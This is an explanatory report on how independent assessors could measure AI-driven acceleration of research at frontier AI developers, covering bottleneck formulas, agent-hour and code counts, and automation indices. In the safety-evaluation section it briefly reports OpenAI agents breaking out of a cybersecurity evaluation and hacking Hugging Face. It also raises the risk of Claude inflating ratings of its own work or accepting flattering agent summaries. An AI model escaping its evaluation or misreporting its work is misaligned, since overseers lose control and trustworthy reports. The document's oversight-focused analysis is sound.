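# Independent audits of AI-driven research acceleration inside frontier AI developers

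## What an audit of research acceleration has to measure

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance raises the rate of AI progress. A factor of 1 means that AI assistance makes no difference, and a factor of 2 means that one year brings the progress that would have taken two years without it. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, say that their models already speed up the research behind the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes this claim based on public benchmarks and previously unreleased internal data. In an audit, an assessor (a person or body outside the developer) examines such a claim. This is difficult because the assessor has to compare the research that happened with the research that would have happened without AI, which never took place.

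"AI research" also needs a definition before anyone measures its speed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, from collecting data to designing better hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also includes research on safety and security, and suggests that it may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure. A developer could therefore report one acceleration factor for all its research even if capabilities research and safety and security research speed up by quite different amounts.

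### Why the pace matters

The pace of AI progress determines how long governments have to respond to it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors, and the successors do the same work better. The paper argues that this loop could compress years of advances into months, while lawmaking and vaccine manufacturing would continue at roughly their present speed. Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how likely this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that much of the acceleration could happen inside companies with few outward signs.

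Developers need the figure for their own decisions, such as judging whether human review can keep up with what their AI systems produce. Many of their staff also want governments to prepare. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Faster progress would bring the public medical advances sooner but give displaced workers less time to retrain. The public depends almost entirely on the developers for evidence, because much of the relevant data exists only on their servers.

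### Uplift, acceleration and the baseline

Uplift is the change in a person's or team's speed or output on given work when they use AI. If an engineer using AI fixes a bug in one hour instead of three, her uplift on that bug is 3. Uplift is narrower than research acceleration. If bug fixing fills a tenth of her week, and her team spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, the company's next model may not arrive any earlier.

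Even within uplift, people use one word for several quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 essay by a safety research organisation about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, separates four:

- Serial labour acceleration: the factor by which everyone at the company would have to work faster, without AI, for the company to be equally well off.
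- Parallel labour acceleration: the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff, again without AI, to be equally well off.
- Current work acceleration: how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work that AI does, such as the share of code lines it writes.

A fourfold serial acceleration is worth much more than a fourfold increase in staff, because extra people duplicate work and some research steps must be done in sequence. Current work acceleration can be even higher, since the work being measured may include low-value tasks that nobody would have attempted by hand. An assessor therefore learns little from a developer that reports "4x" without saying which quantity it means.

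Marginal research impact is the extra research progress that comes from adding a given AI system while staff, compute (processing power) and other tools stay the same. It matters because developers rarely go from no AI to the newest model in one step. Suppose last year's model raised the pace of research to 1.2 times the no-AI rate and this year's model raises it to 1.5 times. Research acceleration is then 1.5, but the new model's marginal impact is a 25 percent gain over last year's model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between the effect of AI use on researchers' productivity, which surveys are meant to measure, and the total research effort that one more unit of AI capability adds.

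All these quantities depend on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system under study. "Without" can mean without any AI model, without any model newer than 2020, or with last year's model instead of this year's, and the result depends on which definition is used. Withdrawing the tools isn't enough to establish the baseline. One Anthropic employee told colleagues they hadn't personally written any code for about five months, and testing such a person without AI would partly measure the effect of being out of practice.

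### From a faster task to a better model

Faster tasks can lead to faster projects, then more experiments, then validated improvements and finally a better model, but the gain can shrink at each step.

Research projects involve much besides the tasks that AI does best. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI and sorted their work into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work. The interviewees expected coding and debugging to be automated first. High-level planning took up relatively little of their time, but a project's success depended on it. Owen concluded that it was unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects. Two years later, Anthropic gave an example: after AI multiplied the volume of code, human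 review became a new bottleneck.

Faster projects produce more experiments only if there are chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the compute that trains a model, the compute that runs experiments and the compute that supplies AI research labour. An assessor should do the same, since chips assigned to one use are unavailable for the others.

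Running more experiments does not necessarily produce more improvements that hold up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model's performance. Small experiments take little compute, but their results may not carry over to a frontier model. At Anthropic, agents made rapid progress on an open problem in AI safety, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In another Anthropic test, models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. The company warns against reading that figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

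An improvement that holds up may still add little to the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already reaches 50 percent of the possible efficiency, further research can at most double its efficiency. Part of the progress between model generations also comes from larger training runs and more data, which faster coding does not provide. And a model can improve at the narrow skills that help AI research without improving much at other work.

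They combine such links by giving each one an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input, and multiplying the elasticities along the chain. If four links each had an elasticity of 0.7 (an invented figure), less than a quarter of a small gain at the first task would reach the model.

### The bottleneck formula

For labour alone, the shrinkage follows a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, first stated for computers with many processors:

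S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of research labour that AI speeds up, s is the factor by which it speeds up that share, and S is the speed-up of labour as a whole. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work and AI speeds up 60 of them tenfold (p = 0.6, s = 10). Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 hours and S is 100/46, or about 2.17. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take 40 hours, so S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), or 2.5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI-assisted work and treats human thought about novel problems as the part that extra agents cannot shorten.

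An assessor can easily get p wrong, because the formula uses the share of hours from before AI arrived. After the speed-up, the assisted tasks fill only 6 of the 46 remaining hours, or 13 percent. An assessor who calculated p from current time sheets would enter 13 percent and get a speed-up of 1.13 instead of 2.17.

Labour is only one input to research. A simple way to include compute is to model research output as labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, which gives the two inputs equal weight. If labour becomes 2.17 times as fast and the stock of chips stays the same, research progresses about 1.47 times as fast (the square root of 2.17). The figures below extend this example and are all hypothetical.

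| Share of labour that AI speeds up (p) | Speed-up on that share (s) | Labour as a whole (S) | Research progress, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10x | 2.17x | 1.47x |
| 60% | unlimited | 2.50x | 1.58x |
| 80% | 10x | 3.57x | 1.89x |
| 90% | 10x | 5.26x | 2.29x |

Increasing the range of tasks AI can do raises the result far more than speeding up the tasks it already does. The calculation also overstates the gain because it assumes the agents use no chips. If they instead use a quarter of the chips that previously ran experiments, the gain in the top row falls from 1.47 to 1.28.

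The weight of 0.5 is a convenient assumption, though other work uses similar values. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates its model with the same exponent on research compute, so that four times the compute doubles research speed. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. Over that range, the 2.17-fold labour speed-up multiplies research progress by between 1.26 and 1.72.

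The form of the equation is also in doubt. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can substitute for compute. The two were strong substitutes in their baseline model, but strong complements in an alternative model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. If they are strong complements, faster labour with a fixed stock of chips would achieve very little. The data were not sufficient to show which model is right.

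Research accounts for only part of AI progress. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a 1.47-fold gain in research progress becomes an overall acceleration of about 1.32. Redwood uses the same reasoning to convert a fourfold serial labour acceleration into AI progress about 1.75 times faster, a little short of the doubling that Anthropic treats as a threshold in its risk assessments.

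The value of p will also change. Toner and colleagues present alternatives to the Amdahl model. In one, each new generation of models takes over more of the remaining tasks, so the ceiling keeps rising. In another, researchers keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so humans remain central, though research may still move fast. The formula describes a developer at one moment, so it isn't a forecast.

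### Growth that AI assistance did not cause

Developers' research would probably have grown quickly in these years even without AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. In the equal-weights example, twice the staff and 3.3 times the chips multiply research input by about 2.6 in a single year, compared with the factor of 1.47 that AI contributed. But new ideas also become harder to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so progress stays steady even though input keeps growing. A credible baseline has to include both the growth in inputs and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

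Better tools and methods are another confounder, and they can change a trend suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of merged code until early 2025. AI-written code is therefore a poor explanation for the 2024 acceleration, though it may have contributed to progress since.

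AI also changes which tasks people take on. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic describes this as work that would not otherwise have been done. Counting it as four years saved would be a mistake, because nobody would have spent those years without AI. An assessor has to estimate the value of the fixes instead.

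Results also lag behind the research that produced them. A model released this year may owe its gains to an idea that someone began developing years ago, before agents could help. Training runs alone can last three months or more. AI's own contribution also shows up late, because a model's benchmark scores reflect the work of the earlier AI systems used to build it.

These factors can hide an acceleration as well as imitate one. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking places its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A steady trend is consistent both with no acceleration and with AI assistance that made up for a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred.

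### Capability tests and safety evaluations

A capability test scores a model on set tasks under set conditions. Such tests can provide early warning, because models acquire abilities before companies put them to use. But high scores don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch's office met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. An audit of acceleration examines an organisation, including its queues, review procedures and budget, because the same model could speed up one developer a good deal and another hardly at all.

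A safety evaluation examines whether a model could cause serious harm and whether the safeguards against that harm work. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That is a grave safety finding, but it doesn't measure how much those agents speed up research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues likewise separate the extent of automation, the pace of progress and human oversight, and propose metrics for each. A developer could hand most of its coding to AI without speeding up much. It could also speed up a lot while its staff lose track of what the systems are doing.

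### The questions for an assessor

A usable estimate of how much faster research goes includes a range, the baseline, the period, and the stage of the research process it describes. The stage matters because, in the same month, a company's engineers might complete one kind of task three times faster than they did without AI while its models improve only 1.3 times faster.

To determine what caused a gain in research speed, the assessor needs to estimate how fast the developer would have moved without the AI system. That estimate requires records of staff, chips, tools and project start dates.

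An audit has to measure the resources behind any gain in research output, including the compute that agents use and the hours people spend instructing and checking them. Otherwise it can't distinguish a developer that doubles its output on the same budget from one that triples its spending to do so. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much compute developers use for AI research labour.

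An audit also has to measure how much of the work people directed. Anthropic reports that its models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The time people spend choosing problems and judging results is part of the share of labour that AI has not sped up, which limits the overall speedup in the bottleneck formula. If models took over those decisions too, that limit would rise, and the developer's staff would have fewer chances to notice errors.

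## Counts of code, experiments and agent work

Most of the figures that developers publish about research acceleration come from their own logs of how long agents ran, how many lines of code staff merged and how many experiments they started. Such counts don't depend on anyone's memory, so they are a natural place for an assessor to start. But they measure activity at an early stage of the process by which faster tasks lead to better models. Their definitions also vary between developers, and even between reports from the same developer.

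### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

The hours are totals across all agents running at the same time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, they include subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. A researcher who runs six agents for four hours logs 24 agent-hours, or three eight-hour workdays. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the company's heaviest 1 percent of users regularly generated more than 60 hours of work a day with Codex, its coding agent.

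These figures do not mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. An agent might finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend all night on a dead end. The total includes hours from failed sessions, and OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

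OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the running of trained models) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not its own costs. OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives much higher figures for October. The September values come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the October running time comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

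| Measure at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile daily use | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | not given | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day |

The two running-time figures have different denominators, so comparing them directly would give the wrong growth rate. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per working day. Growth since August would then be about 2.6-fold, rather than the 1.8-fold calculated from the raw figures.

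The dollar figures are easier to compare over time. Emberson fitted trends to them for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* and found the recent growth rate given in the title. Part of the early growth looks large only because it began near zero. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in agent output for the typical research employee, but that employee hardly used agents at the start of the year.

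Spending can also jump for reasons mostly unrelated to the amount of work. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the median in OpenAI's chart stayed around $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A new model can raise spending because people give it more work, because it uses more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the same work, or because each token has a higher list price. If the price per token doubled and nothing else changed, agent use would appear to double on the chart. An assessor would need token counts, prices and model versions to separate these causes.

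OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It also says that its logs cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. These caveats matter more now that the numbers are being used for other purposes. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from AI, uses the 3.1 figure as an example from the company's own staff.

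### Experiments per person

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the rise correlates with the adoption of Codex, but that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. A team with twice the chips can run twice the experiments without any help from AI. But the team might not have been able to keep the extra chips busy without agents, and the count can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

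Agents also reduce the human time each experiment takes, so researchers no longer limit themselves to the ones they expect to learn from. Suppose a researcher used to spend an afternoon setting up each experiment. She ran ten a month, and four affected a later decision. With agents she runs forty, and six affect a decision. Her count has quadrupled, but the number of useful results has risen by only half. Experiments also range in size from one chip for an hour to thousands of chips for weeks, so a developer that switches from a few large experiments to many small ones will report a higher count on the same compute.

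The average number of experiments per person can also change when the number of people running them changes. If 100 people run 1,000 experiments, they average 10 each. If 20 people who ran only one each then stop, the remaining 80 average 12.25, even though the company's total has fallen to 980.

### Shares and volumes of code

The other widely published count is the share of code written by AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged to production, the code that the company's systems run on. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, not people.

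Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30 percent. Both figures date from a time when AI coding mostly meant accepting suggestions in an editor, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's share in 2026.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much code a team produces. If a team merges 1,000 lines a week and AI begins to write 800 of them, the AI share rises from zero to 80 percent while the team still merges 1,000 lines. The share may show how much typing staff have handed over to AI, but not what they did with the time they saved.

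Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The baseline is also a little uncertain, because elsewhere in the same document Anthropic gives it as 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the year in which output per engineer began to climb.

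If Claude wrote 80 percent of the code and each engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024, the other 20 percent would equal 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. This is puzzling because engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. The remainder could be mostly automatically generated files and Claude's code that the attribution system missed. An assessor who could inspect it would learn whether the 2024 and 2026 totals count the same kind of material.

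### What eight times as much code could mean

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. He begins with the same kind of formula as the earlier example of labour and compute, but his two inputs are code and everything else a researcher does:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays constant, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, so eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times the output.

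The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. When Kwa varies that degree, his answer barely changes:

- If the two are strong complements, extra code is worth little unless other work keeps up, and researchers shift their hours away from coding. Eight times the code then requires a speed-up of about 23-fold per hour of coding. The hours this frees for other work still raise output about 2.75-fold.
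- If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend 95 percent of their time coding. A 4.2-fold speed-up per hour is then enough to produce eight times the code, and output rises about 3.07-fold.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the code itself. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, ten people completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI (95 percent confidence interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold figure by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. Using that figure, a version of his model where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code shows research output rising by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08.

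Agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He thinks such code may be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. His model assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most, but some may write more code because working with agents is fun.

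Kwa's overall estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5-fold. This is one person's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second human did. The argument still shows that an eightfold rise in code need not mean anything close to an eightfold rise in research. Internal data could narrow the range considerably. Time records would show whether researchers now spend 17, 50 or 95 percent of their hours coding, and a sample of code changes from before and after agents came into use would show how much longer the code for a given function has become.

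Another approach is to estimate the effort behind each change, regardless of its length. Epoch AI did this for 7,524 pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose for a shared codebase. Three AI models read each request's description, commit messages, file sizes and a sample of the changed code, then estimated how long the work would have taken a person. Epoch used the median estimate. The models saw one request at a time, so they could not tell when code came from somewhere else or had already been counted. Epoch removed six requests for that reason, and the trend did not change. This method is less affected by needlessly long code, but it still counts hours for work that may not have been worth doing.

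### Activity and output at other companies

Some software companies outside the frontier have given researchers the kind of access that AI developers have not, which makes them a useful check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

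They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes trends that affected the whole company. It also avoids comparing AI users directly with non-users, which would have been misleading because the early adopters had already been far more prolific.

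Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Across the company, pull requests per person approached the target only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By then, throughput had roughly doubled, and the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

The doubling reflected at least some real growth in output, since the added requests were larger than before and more of them were features and bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer handled about twice as many requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code. He and colleagues stress that the exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. They treat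 the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because the company paid for AI tools without usage limits.

A pull request is an intermediate product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang also studied releases of finished software. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their results, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. The essay *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a chart, apparently from the same work, in which lines of code rise more than tenfold and releases on the code-sharing site GitHub rise far less. The essay adds that even a release is often not the end of the production process.

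Neither study covers research at a frontier developer, where the final product is a better model and a shortage of chips may limit progress more than a shortage of code. The gap between code and useful results could therefore be wider there than in ordinary software, but it could also be narrower if much of the code is for internal experiments that don't need to be polished or attract customers.

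### Rework, labels and changes of tool

Rework adds to most counts of activity. A change that needs three later repairs counts as four merged changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so repairs after merging don't explain the gain there. Rework can also happen before merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Each extra round can mean more agent hours and more lines written for the same final change.

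Logging also changes as companies switch tools. The company in He and colleagues' study had usage data for the coding tool Cursor from February 2025 until it retired the tool a year later, and for Anthropic's Claude Code from July 2025. Anyone who tracked Cursor alone would have seen AI use fall to zero while it was growing. The researchers could not observe how staff or software attached the company's "created by AI" label, so they dated each developer's adoption from the usage logs instead.

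Part of the growth in logged agent activity is work that people used to do without logging it. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that has picked up the questions, and it believes that agents now answer many of them. This may save colleagues a good deal of time, but it also adds to OpenAI's counts of tokens and running time, which never included the help that colleagues gave.

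### Logs that an assessor should request

Published totals are not enough to sort out these possibilities. An assessor should ask for the records beneath them, beginning well before staff adopted agents:

- Event-level records of every merged change, agent session and experiment, with the time, project, person, tool and model version. These would let the assessor recompute the published figures and see whether a handful of heavy users account for most of the growth.
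- Written definitions of terms such as "researcher", "experiment", "active contributor" and "AI-written", with the date of every revision. Kwa notes that Anthropic counts as an active contributor anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months, so a salesperson who tries out Claude Code once could lower the average for a year. The assessor should apply one fixed definition to the whole period.
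- Monthly headcount by role, with hours worked and the division of time between coding, review and other research.
- The compute that each experiment used, and separately the compute that agents used to prepare and analyse it. OpenAI's experiment counts go back to January 2025, a year before its median researcher used agents more than modestly, so they could supply a baseline if the company can match them to compute records.
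- Reverted changes, rewritten code, crashed or duplicate experiments, and agent sessions that staff abandoned. A developer may keep poor records of these, since nobody needs them for a product launch, and the assessor should ask early whether they exist.

With these records, an assessor could randomly sample experiments from 2025 and 2026 and trace whether each result led to a change in a later training run. The assessor could then divide the number of experiments that led to a change by the staff hours and compute spent on the whole sample, including the failures. Agents could not raise this rate simply by running more experiments.

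## Who set the goals and judged the results

Tracing an improvement to one experiment doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Someone had to think of the experiment, notice when it went wrong and decide that the result was good enough to use. As long as people do all three, they limit how much agents can speed up research.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this took two hours instead of the usual two to three days. If the engineer had begun by telling Claude to look at the debugging flags, the fix would have been the same, but the engineer would have supplied the most useful idea. An assessor could tell the two cases apart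 only by reading the prompts.

For each project, an assessor should record who chose the question, who designed the work, who intervened and who accepted the result. The answers often differ. When Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, they designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided in advance what would count as success by writing the scoring rubric.

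Acceptance may be the hardest of these to establish. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. A person who approves a change may have read it closely, or may have only seen the automated review and clicked a button. The approvals without comment that He and colleagues found are ambiguous in the same way. The assessor needs to know what the approver read and whether they have ever rejected a change.

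### Epoch AI's phases and automation levels

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, often with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its entries for computer researchers are too broad for an audit. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks at frontier developers, which its authors compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. They group the tasks into six phases:

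- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the servers that deliver models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and other people's research.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Epoch split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divided work more finely where the work requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Without these divisions, a developer could report that AI runs its experiments even if agents only watch for crashes and a person decides whether each run is worth continuing.

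The authors then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic writes these levels as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the task and review everything |
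| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

An AI system that "leads" a task at AL4 may not have chosen it. Agents could work at AL4 on every task in the Build phase while people made every choice in the Decide phase. An average across all six phases would hide this difference, so an assessor should ask for ratings by phase.

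Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to improve them. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do research in ways that don't resemble human work. For example, they might not need to write memos about their findings if they can communicate in other ways. An assessor who kept the 2026 task list for several years could end up measuring the automation of tasks that no longer matter.

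### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index alongside measures of agent oversight and compute allocation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype. On the index, the share of work led by Claude (AL4) rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, as Raj also reported in *AI is now building AI*. That leaves more than 64 percent at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

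Claude uses Epoch's scale to rate the R&D tasks in internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. The ratings give the share of work at each level. An assessor would have to check the choice of records, the weight given to each task and Claude's ratings.

Written records are incomplete. Two researchers may agree over lunch to abandon a project and never write down why, while an agent leaves a log of every command. If the sample includes many agent logs, it will overstate the agents' role. It could also understate their role if staff discuss difficult decisions at length on Slack and barely mention routine work that agents finished overnight. The assessor could compare the sampled tasks with staff calendars and computing records to see which kinds of work are missing.

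A "share of work" also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a team completes 80 tasks that would each take a person one hour and 20 that would each take 20 hours. AI leads half of the short tasks and none of the long ones. It therefore leads 40 percent of the work by number of tasks, but about 8 percent by hours (40 out of 480). Weighting by compute would give a third figure. The assessor should obtain the weights and recalculate the index with different ones to see how much the result changes.

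Claude's role as the rater is a more serious problem because Claude also did much of the work. It might favour work that resembles its own, or accept an agent's flattering summary of what the agent did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even a modest bias would matter because so much of the work is at AL3, just below the threshold. For example, 1,000 equally weighted tasks might include 700 that are really at AL3 and 200 at AL4. If Claude wrongly moved a tenth of the AL3 tasks up a level and made no other mistakes, the index would show 27 percent at AL4 instead of 20.

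If much of the work was already at AL3 in February, that month's figure is some evidence that the rater did not regularly move AL3 tasks up to AL4. A rater that did would have put more than 1 percent of the work at AL4. This holds only if the same model applied the same instructions to both months. Otherwise, part of the increase could come from a change of rater. An assessor should have a single version of the model rate the February and August records again, in mixed order and without dates, and have people rate a random subset.

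Even with perfect ratings, the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent would not mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. Suppose engineers had to correct Claude five times on a typical task in February and twice in August, and raters put the boundary between AL3 and AL4 at three corrections. Those tasks would all cross the boundary, even though each engineer's job had changed only moderately. The index also doesn't measure speed. AI can speed up a task a lot at AL2 or AL3, and it can lead a task without finishing it sooner, so an assessor can't use 26 percent as p in the bottleneck formula.

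No work reached AL5, partly because the definition is demanding. Epoch's rubric allows "little or no human involvement" in a single task. Anthropic's description, as Mint reports it, requires an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. A task might therefore meet Epoch's definition but not Anthropic's if someone looked at it briefly before release.

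In an outside review in November 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised one of METR's conclusions by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of all tasks, if most of those tasks are not among the most important. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The company withheld details of what is driving its speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

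### Planning and human intervention at OpenAI

OpenAI used Epoch's phases differently, to classify the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produced. It found that every category grew between January and August 2026, including technical help and the monitoring of runs. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and high-level planning remained a minimal share.

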